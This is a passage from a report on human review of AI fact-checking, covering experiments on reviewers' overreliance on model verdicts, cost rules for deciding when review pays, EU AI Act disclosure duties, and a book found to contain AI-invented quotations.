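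Workers with the explanation also did worse than the model alone, scoring 74% compared with 78%. They accepted about two-thirds of the model's wrong answers and rejected 13% of its right ones.

Workers who caught a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and had a grave in New York. The model called this false, but then explained that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Current models make such obvious mistakes less often, so their remaining errors are harder to notice without looking at the evidence.

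*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also found that help from a language model can make people accept more AI answers without improving their judgement. People judged AI answers, 70% of which were right, using the full document, selected passages or a language model. The group with the language model trusted the answers more and accepted them more often, but average accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

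### Four remedies and their measured effects

Designers have tried to reduce overreliance by changing what the reviewer sees, and when. Two further experiments help to compare these remedies.

The Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) asked online workers to check sentences written by Google's Gemini. A second AI model searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups of workers saw different parts of this output. The main results concern the 280 sentences on which the second model was least confident.

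In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each, with verdicts from Qwen2.5-14B, a medium-sized open model. They chose the claims so that half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could either use the verdict or ask for more research.

The table shows how each remedy changed the share of correct decisions, in percentage points. For Warren's experiment, a decision counts as correct if the participant used a right verdict or declined a wrong one.

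| Remedy | Compared with | Model right | Model wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations for both sides | One explanation with a verdict | −14 | +21 | Si and colleagues |
| Passages without a verdict | One explanation with a verdict | −8 | +19 | Si and colleagues |
| Search results and quotations without a verdict | No help | +8 | +2.5 | Jain and colleagues |
| Explanation of the model's uncertainty | Verdict and certainty score only | −1 | +3 | Warren and colleagues |

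The differences in the last row could be due to chance, as could the 2.5 points in the row above it.

**Judging first** is not in the table because none of these experiments compared people who judged before seeing the AI's answer with people who judged afterwards. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research by Buçinca and others in which judging first reduced overreliance. But everyone in the GPT-5.1 experiment rated the headlines first, and the model's wrong verdicts still changed their minds. Judging first also leaves a record of where the person and the model disagree, which an editor can use to decide what to check again.

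**Evidence for both sides** made workers better at rejecting wrong answers but worse at accepting right ones. Many picked the more convincing side. In the model's supporting explanation for one claim, Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager, and in its opposing explanation he ranked fifth. Fifth was correct, but workers could not tell that from the two texts. In the Google DeepMind study, accuracy was about the same with a similar debate format as with no help, whether the model was right or wrong, possibly because raters ignored the debate.

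**Showing uncertainty** through a written explanation had little effect. Qwen might write, for example, that its certainty was lower because two sources conflicted. People who read such explanations used 32% of the wrong verdicts. The figure was 36% for people who saw only the verdict and a certainty score, and 39% for people who read an ordinary explanation of the verdict. Some people found the uncertainty explanations confusing.

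The score influenced people, who used 63% of verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. This didn't help them, because the experiment included wrong verdicts with high scores and right ones with low scores. The confidence scores in the Google DeepMind study were fairly reliable, but raters who saw a verdict and its score still did worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong. Vaccaro's 2024 analysis also found no significant benefit from showing confidence.

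**Sources without a verdict** were the only form of help in the Google DeepMind study that significantly improved accuracy when the model was right without reducing it when the model was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% on sentences the model had judged correctly, but significantly lowered accuracy on those it had misjudged. The evidence still has to be complete. In Si's experiment, the ten passages contained everything needed for 81.5% of the claims, and people did worse on the rest.

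Which remedy is best also depends on how accurate the model is. In Si's experiment, replacing the explanation with passages lost 8 points when the model was right and gained 19 when it was wrong. These balance out if the model is right about 70% of the time. Suppose a better model is right on 950 of 1,000 claims and people respond as they did in 2023:

| Shown to the reviewer | Right answers overturned | Errors accepted |
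|---|---|---|
| Verdict and explanation | 124 | 33 |
| Passages only | 200 | 23 |

Passages would prevent ten more errors than the explanation but cause 76 more wrong rejections. An organisation that researches a claim further before rejecting the model's answer may accept this, because the wrong rejections would mostly just add time. An organisation that publishes the reviewer's first judgement would do better with the explanation, and better still with the model alone.

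### Getting reviewers to open the evidence

Evidence only helps if people look at it. Warren and colleagues put two documents for each claim in the same window as the verdict, where participants could open them with one click. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies with links to outside websites, 10% to 28% of people clicked. Participants had few distractions and five minutes per claim, which encouraged reading, but a newsroom tool could easily copy the layout.

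Explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence. Among those who saw no real explanation, 83% opened all of it, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Some participants also treated statistics as a sign of reliability, because the researchers had removed the names of the sources, which a professional fact-checker would want to see.

People can use a checking tool and still fail to verify a chatbot's answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one checking tool, but some accepted chatbot answers without verifying them or asked the same chatbot to check itself. An editor who asks the drafting model "are you sure?" gets no independent check either. Participants also agreed more often with a chatbot that had a warm manner, specifically when it was wrong.

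### A pair that beat both partners

People and a model can be more accurate together than either is alone when people concentrate on the cases where they are stronger. In the Google DeepMind study, the AI model was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, and the majority vote of several human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, the model was right on 60.5% and the human majority on 71.3%.

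Jain and colleagues therefore kept the model's answers where it was confident and used the human raters' majority answer for those 280. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the raters also saw search results and quotations, it reached 91.3%, better than either the model or the raters alone.

The gain is real but probably smaller than it looks. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off that worked best on the same sentences they used to report the result. The raters who saw the evidence took part later, and some had practised in earlier rounds. When the researchers repeated the whole test with practised raters and no AI help, the combined score was 90.3%. Each sentence also needed several human judgements, which a small fact-checking organisation could not collect for every claim.

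Practice changed which kinds of help were useful. Raters working alone improved from 75.1% accuracy in the first round to 82.7% in the last. By then, search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the model's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy. A tool that helps new staff may therefore make experienced staff less accurate, and a test run in the week it was introduced would not show this.

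### What people learn from AI help

Reviewers can also lose practice if a model does the research for them. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 961 American adults and a fact-checking system built on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. One group received a summary with a verdict and sources. An exploratory group chose which evidence to look at and made judgements as they went. A self-search group got only instructions and used whatever tools they liked, and a control group read unrelated news.

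| Group | Accuracy straight afterwards | Accuracy on new claims ten days later, without Althea |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Exploratory | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Self-search | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

Althea helped people judge claims much more accurately while they were using it. Ten days later, its users did no better on new claims than people who had only read the news. They had also forgotten much of what they learned about the original claims, and their accuracy on those had fallen from about 85% to 58%.

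The self-search group's advantage is less certain. Churina and colleagues recruited that group later rather than randomly assigning people to it. Only 46% of its members returned after ten days, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups, and the more capable members may have been more likely to return. They also did the same unaided task both times, while Althea's users practised with the tool and then had to work without it.

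The experiment is a weak test of the effect of withholding a verdict. The paper's introduction describes the exploratory version as giving no verdict, but the discussion says that participants received one after reviewing the evidence. The paper also does not separate cases where Althea was right from cases where it was wrong, so the high immediate scores do not show that users could catch its mistakes.

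For newsrooms, the main concern is the lack of lasting improvement. Junior staff who only approve a model's checks may never learn to do the research themselves, and would then be poorly prepared to review the model's. This is an inference from one session with members of the public, but newsrooms could easily guard against the risk by having staff regularly check some claims without AI.

### How far the results apply to professionals

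No published experiment appears to have measured how often professional fact-checkers accept right and wrong AI verdicts when given a mix of both. The journalists in Altoe's study rated how convincing summaries were, and only two professionals took part in the human tests of Co-FactChecker. Almost everything known about overreliance in fact-checking therefore comes from studies of the public.

The closest evidence on experts comes from *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), in which specialists with PhD-level training checked claims in AI-written research reports on their own subjects. The researchers hid test claims with known answers among the others and had inserted an error into most of them. The specialists first judged alone and got 60.8% of the test claims right. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they reviewed verdicts and reasons from three increasingly capable AI agents,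 one after another.

The researchers also recorded how individual judgements changed:

| Specialist at first | AI agent | Specialist after review | Share of test claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |

By these figures, the agent alone was right on about 73% of the claims and the specialists were right on about 81% after review, so the pair achieved complementarity. When a specialist had been right and the agent was wrong, the specialist adopted the agent's answer only about one time in six. But when both had been wrong, the specialist never found the error, because comparing answers exposes mistakes only where the two disagree.

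These specialists worked in better conditions than most reviewers. They knew the subject, had judged the claim beforehand and knew that hidden tests affected their pay. No comparison group took a second look without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from spending more time on the same claims. Part of it might also reflect the specialists growing more suspicious, since 120 of the 143 test claims contained inserted errors and someone who rejected everything could have scored about 84%.

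When professional fact-checkers know the topic and have time, they are probably more like these specialists than like online workers. In an example from Sahnan and colleagues, a model checking a claim about guns relied on an inauthentic source that professionals had cited only to show where the claim was spreading. The model also failed to distinguish a ban on assault weapons from a ban on all guns. Someone who follows gun politics would notice both mistakes quickly.

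A professional working to a deadline on an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position as Si's workers, with a fluent explanation and little independent knowledge to test it against. Newsrooms should therefore assume the same general risk, though not the same percentages, at least until someone tests it on professionals. Between about a fifth and half of the verdicts in the studies by Si and Warren were wrong, so the results may not hold for reviewers who rarely see an error.

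Experts who overrule the model are not always right. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts checking claims in AI-written news agreed only moderately, scoring 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and other experts had called true. The AI was right, or the claim was ambiguous, in 60% of cases. For example, experts had accepted a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some were still in force.

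A newsroom can test its own reviewers with the method Huang used. An editor could insert 20 known errors into the queue over a few months, making sure that none reaches publication, and count how many the reviewers catch. The editor could also include some difficult but correct verdicts to see how often the reviewers wrongly reject them.

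## How much human review a workflow needs

Reading everything a model produces may take an editor more time than the model saved. An editor who reads only some of it has to decide which outputs can go unreviewed. That decision depends on how often the model is wrong, how many of its errors a reviewer would catch, and how much damage the errors the reviewer misses would do.

### When review pays

Reviewing an output is worth the cost when

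p × d × c > r

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the share of errors the reviewer catches, c is the cost of an error that gets through, and r is the cost of the review. The left side is the average loss that review prevents.

The table applies the rule to three cases, with invented numbers and working time at €40 an hour.

| | Match suggested to a fact-checker | Same match posted publicly | Verdict on a named person |
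|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance of error | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| d, share of errors caught | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| c, cost of an error | €2 | €50 | €20,000 |
| r, cost of review | €0.67 | €0.67 | €40 |
| Loss prevented (p × d × c) | €0.16 | €4 | €160 |
| Does review pay? | No | Yes | Yes |

When a tool suggests an old fact-check to someone who will read it before using it anyway, a wrong suggestion wastes three minutes. Having a second person screen the suggestions takes about four times as much time as it saves. If the tool publishes the same match as a correction, a mistake misleads readers and embarrasses the organisation, so a minute of review is worthwhile.

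The third column could represent a verdict that a councillor took a bribe. Review is worthwhile here even though the model is rarely wrong and the reviewer misses most of its errors. It would stop being worthwhile only if the model's error rate fell below 0.5%.

The cost of an error is the hardest number to estimate. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 20.4% of organisations faced legal action over their journalism in 2025, up from 16.4% a year earlier, but the survey does not show how many of those cases involved a mistake. The €20,000 covers only the organisation's own losses, but c should also include the damage to an innocent councillor's reputation.

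The rule can also show when to add another reader. If each reader catches 40% of the remaining errors, a second reader of the bribery verdict prevents a further €96 of losses, a third €58 and a fourth €35. The fourth reader therefore saves less than the €40 the reading costs. In practice, extra readers probably save less than these figures, because readers tend to miss the same errors.

The simple rule leaves out the harm reviewers can do by overturning right answers. The reviewer in the previous section's example overturned 6.7% of them. If each mistaken objection leads to two more hours of research, the average cost is 0.98 × 0.067 × €80, or about €5 per verdict. But if the reviewer publishes a wrong verdict instead of the right one, the average is 0.98 × 0.067 × €20,000, or about €1,300, eight times what the review saves. A reviewer should therefore be free to stop a serious verdict, but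 should not replace it without new research.

### Four review regimes

| Regime | What a person reviews | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | Every output | Enough staff, and reviewers who catch errors |
| Confidence threshold | Outputs on which the model is unsure | Confidence scores that match the model's real accuracy |
| Topic or stakes | Outputs on sensitive subjects | A reliable way to recognise those subjects |
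| Random audit | A sample, usually after release | Errors that someone can undo |

**Full review** suits work that comes in small quantities. A team that publishes five articles a week can read each one several times, but it can't do that with 10,000 suggested matches. In the network's survey, 61.7% of organisations have ten or fewer full-time employees.

**A confidence threshold** follows from the same rule. Review pays when p is greater than r / (d × c), so a person should review any output on which the model's confidence is below

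1 − r / (d × c)

This gives a threshold of 58% for the internal match suggestion and 99.5% for the verdict on a named person. A model output with 90% confidence would therefore need human review only for the verdict.

This works only if the scores are calibrated, which means the model is right on about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. Suppose it produces 1,000 outputs, 800 with 98% confidence and 200 with 70%. If the scores are calibrated, there are 16 errors in the larger group and 60 in the smaller one, so reviewing the smaller group, a fifth of the outputs, exposes 60 of the 76 errors. If the scores are unrelated to accuracy, the same review exposes only about 15.

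A team can test calibration on past claims whose answers it knows. High thresholds are hard to test, because it takes several hundred checked outputs to tell a model that is right 99.5% of the time from one that is right 98%. Calibration can also be worse on new kinds of claims. Early in a news story, for example, a model may be very confident in a false claim because many articles repeat it.

**Review by topic or stakes** sends certain kinds of claims to a person, however confident the model is. A newsroom might decide in advance that a person must review every accusation against an identifiable individual, all medical advice and anything about how to vote. The risk is that the sorting step misses a case. For example, a post about school dinners may accuse the school's only cook of poisoning children. Doubtful cases should therefore generally go to review. Newsrooms can also combine the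 two methods by reviewing all accusations and using a confidence threshold for everything else.

Under a random audit, outputs go out before anyone has checked them. That is acceptable for a ranked list of claims, which an editor can reorder at any time. It is a poor way to handle accusations, because screenshots of a false accusation remain after it is withdrawn. The auditor also needs the authority to switch the system off or correct its output.

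### What an audit can establish

Suppose an auditor draws 300 outputs at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean sample would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

or just under 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation is that a clean sample of n items puts the rate below about 3/n. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

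This assumes that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who catches only 40% of them could find no errors in 300 items even if the true error rate were as high as 2.5%. Auditors should therefore go back to the evidence, since people who read a model's explanation often accept its mistakes.

An audit that finds no errors is only weak evidence that rare, serious errors are absent. If one output in 2,000 falsely accused someone of a crime, a system that produced 20,000 outputs a year would make about ten such accusations, but an audit of 300 outputs would have an 86% chance of finding none. Showing that the rate was below one in 2,000 would take a sample of about 6,000 with no false accusations. Sampling accusations more heavily is more efficient, provided the auditor corrects for this when calculating the overall error rate.

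An audit result also goes out of date, because the error rate can change with a new model version, new instructions or the start of an election campaign.

A newsroom can estimate p, the model's error rate, through random audits. It can estimate d, the share of errors that reviewers catch, by planting known errors in the review queue, as described in the previous section. These are two of the four numbers in the rule, and the newsroom can work out a third, r, from its own timesheets.

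### What fact-checkers do now

In the network's survey covering 2025, fact-checkers used AI mostly for work before publication. Research or information gathering was the most common use, at 77.4% of organisations, followed by translation at 55.5%. Fewer used it to produce images, video or audio (37.2%) or for writing or editing (30.7%).

The share of organisations with AI guidelines rose from 32% in 2024 to 50.4% in 2025, and another 27% were preparing them. Only 40% of organisations said they tell readers when AI has played a significant part in a fact-check, though 51.5% said the question did not apply to them. The survey report gives no figures on how much AI output people review.

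Faktograf, a Croatian fact-checking organisation, sets separate principles for editorial work and for administrative and technical work in its *Code of Conduct on the Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Technologies* (2025), a simple way of matching review to the stakes. *Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Fact-Checking*, a study of the views of fact-checkers and scholars in Spain, concludes that AI should complement professional judgement, under ethical codes written for the purpose. Practice is still unsettled. At a panel described in PolitiFact's *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges* (2026), one speaker said newsrooms had "more questions than answers" about using AI efficiently.

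### What they want from the tools

Liu and colleagues brought 22 fact-checkers from nine countries together with designers and AI researchers, and the group came up with 11 ideas for tools. Many of these use AI where a mistake would do little harm. For example, participants wanted it to draft briefs, the short internal notes that set out a claim, a likely verdict and a research plan. Editors use briefs to choose what to investigate, so fact-checkers should catch an error during the research. Participants also wanted help finding the right official database and writing a query for it, but they insisted on confirming the origin of the information themselves.

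A newsroom could also reverse the usual roles, so that the fact-checker writes the article and AI looks for unsupported steps and argues the other side. This review costs almost nothing to run, so it could be used on every article. It might reveal that the minister's starting figure is missing, and a bad objection wastes only a few minutes. The fact-checker still has to judge each objection, however, and if too many are poor, people will soon learn to ignore them all.

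Participants also wanted control over the scores that claim-selection tools produce. One expected to set a personal threshold after using a tool for long enough, and another wanted to see the tool's error rate. The workshops took place in 2023 or earlier, so participants' views of what AI can do are out of date, but setting a threshold still requires knowing the tool's error rate.

The fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed found unexplained scores confusing. The director of a Polish organisation asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another Polish fact-checker said a bare 70% would only make them more sceptical, and that it would be much more useful to know the score was low because a key report came from a scientist with several retracted papers. Some interviewees ran the same image through several AI detectors and compared the results, which helps only if the detectors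 make different mistakes.

Above all, the interviewees wanted to be able to repeat the work. All ten said readers should be able to retrace a published fact-check, so a tool would have to record its search terms, the sources it checked and why it chose them. One interviewee avoided paid AI detectors because readers could not use them to repeat the check. Seven wanted to know a tool's origin and training data, partly to judge whether it would work in their language or region.

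Such records lower r in the review rule, because the reviewer does not have to reconstruct the search. They should also raise d, because the reviewer can see from a list of searches what the model never looked for. But the records would have to be short. One journalist recalled a claim-detection tool whose makers explained it with a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which she could not follow.

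### Will fact-checkers supervise batches?

Caulfield, whose agent checked 82 images overnight, predicts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising "a largely batched, AI-driven process". Caulfield expects the profession to continue to thrive but thinks it will have to change quickly.

A batch still needs review. If a person spends 15 minutes opening the sources behind each of 82 checks, the review takes more than 20 hours. Sorting the batch would reduce that time. Suppose 60 of the images are old hoaxes with a clear match in an archive, which takes two minutes to confirm, and the other 22 need 15 minutes each. The total is seven and a half hours, about one working day. Skipping the review would require much more evidence about the agent's accuracy. Even if all 82 checks had been correct, they would only have shown that its error rate was below about 3.6%.

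Cost and poor language support are further obstacles. In the network's survey, 48.9% of organisations named high costs as a challenge in using AI, and almost three-quarters had budgets under $500,000. Another challenge, named by 36.5%, was poor support for languages other than English. A Nigerian journalist told Warren and colleagues that most AI tools could not understand his accent. Tools have improved since then, but organisations that cannot pay for the best ones may not benefit for some time.

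Many fact-checkers expect slower change. Most organisations in the network's survey expected AI to play only a supporting role, although they answered in February 2026, before much of that year's progress. A supporting role could include batch work if people still approve every result.

Caulfield's forecast seems most plausible for recycled images and other claims that have left traces online. It is less convincing for claims that depend on a reply from a ministry or a witness, because a larger batch would only produce more unanswered questions. The mid-2027 deadline for the whole profession looks too early, because many organisations lack the money or a good tool in their language.

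### Who answers for a mistake

When a published verdict is wrong, the fact-checking organisation has to correct it, deal with complaints and perhaps defend it in court. A model cannot take on these duties, even if it wrote nearly all of the text.

Professional codes already assign most review duties. The International Fact-Checking Network's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* does not mention AI, but it applies to an article whoever or whatever drafted it. Members must state who exercises editorial control and how. They must also publish a corrections policy, correct mistakes openly and tell readers that they can report violations to the network. Some of the rules on evidence would be hard for an AI draft to meet. Members must use primary sources where suitable ones exist, and must normally check each key element of a claim against more than one named source.

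European fact-checkers have a second set of standards, run by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN). The EFCSN reviews approved organisations every two years and takes complaints about them, according to Full Fact's *International networks*. According to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【新國際標準來了】歐洲事實查核查核標準獲壓倒性通過 EFCSN 力推更高行業標準*, the European standards are stricter and more specific than the international code, and an organisation that breaks them can lose its certification. An organisation that repeatedly published AI errors without correcting them would therefore risk its certification as well as its readers' trust.

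Making one editor responsible helps only if that editor has the time to read the text and the power to reject it. Otherwise the editor takes the blame for errors that nobody had a real chance to catch.

### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

European law now links human review to disclosure. The European Commission's *Article 50* requires anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate text to disclose this if the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, as most fact-checks would be. Apart from an exception for law enforcement, the only exemption is for text that "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and for which a person or organisation "holds editorial responsibility for the publication".

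The obligation took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The later date in some reports, 2 December 2026, applies to a separate duty for makers of AI systems already on the market to add machine-readable marks to their output, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

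In the full text of its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) sets a fairly high standard for review:

- People with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text, and they must at least check its facts.
- Spell-checking, automated review and quick approval without engaging with the content do not count.
- If AI makes a substantive change after an editor has approved the text, the exemption no longer applies.
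- Somebody must hold ultimate legal responsibility for publication, and readers should be able to find that party's name and contact details easily.

The duty to disclose falls on the organisation. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* states that journalists working under the organisation's instructions do not count as separate users of the system, and that the organisation remains responsible when it brings in freelancers.

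How an organisation reviews AI-written fact-checks affects which ones need a label. If it reviews every one properly, it can publish them without a label. If it uses a confidence threshold or a random audit, the texts that nobody reviewed need a label. An AI translation made after the editor approved the original also needs one, unless someone reviews the translation. This matters because more than half of the organisations in the network's survey use AI to translate.

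Organisations can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, notes that media companies that sign may rely on their existing editorial procedures. The law allows unreviewed AI text if the publisher labels it. The exemption for reviewed text depends on whether a review took place, not on what the reviewer found, so it does not show that a text is accurate.

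### False quotations in a book about truth

In May 2026 Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects people's grasp of reality. A week later, The New York Times reported that it contained invented and misattributed quotations. The technology journalist Kara Swisher said she never spoke the words it attributed to her. In *New Book on AI Contains Fake AI-Generated Quotes*, Schaub quotes Rosenbaum admitting that he used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. He took "full responsibility" and promised to correct future editions.

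The errors in the book got past its author, a fact-checker and the publisher. Rosenbaum says he marked in his notes what had come from AI and sent those claims to a fact-checker who worked with the publisher. It is not publicly known whether he had marked the false quotations, or what the fact-checker did with them.

Old habits may explain part of the failure. Fact-checkers have usually been able to assume that an author copied a direct quotation from somewhere, so they could concentrate on checking the surrounding claims. A language model can produce a quotation that sounds like the speaker and fits the argument but has no source. A reviewer may catch most wrong dates and hardly any invented quotations, and an average value of d in the review rule would hide the difference.

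The errors also varied. Rosenbaum attributed one genuine quotation to the speaker's book, but it came from a radio interview. Another quotation contained several invented words, although the speaker said it did not misrepresent his views. A reviewer who checked only whether each quotation sounded plausible would probably have approved both.

The remedy is to find every quotation in its original source. Wired, which had published an excerpt from the book, said its own fact-checkers had verified all the quotations in the excerpt. Software can search an online text for the exact words in seconds, so this is one of the quickest checks available. If no source turns up, someone can ask the person quoted, as the Times did with Swisher.
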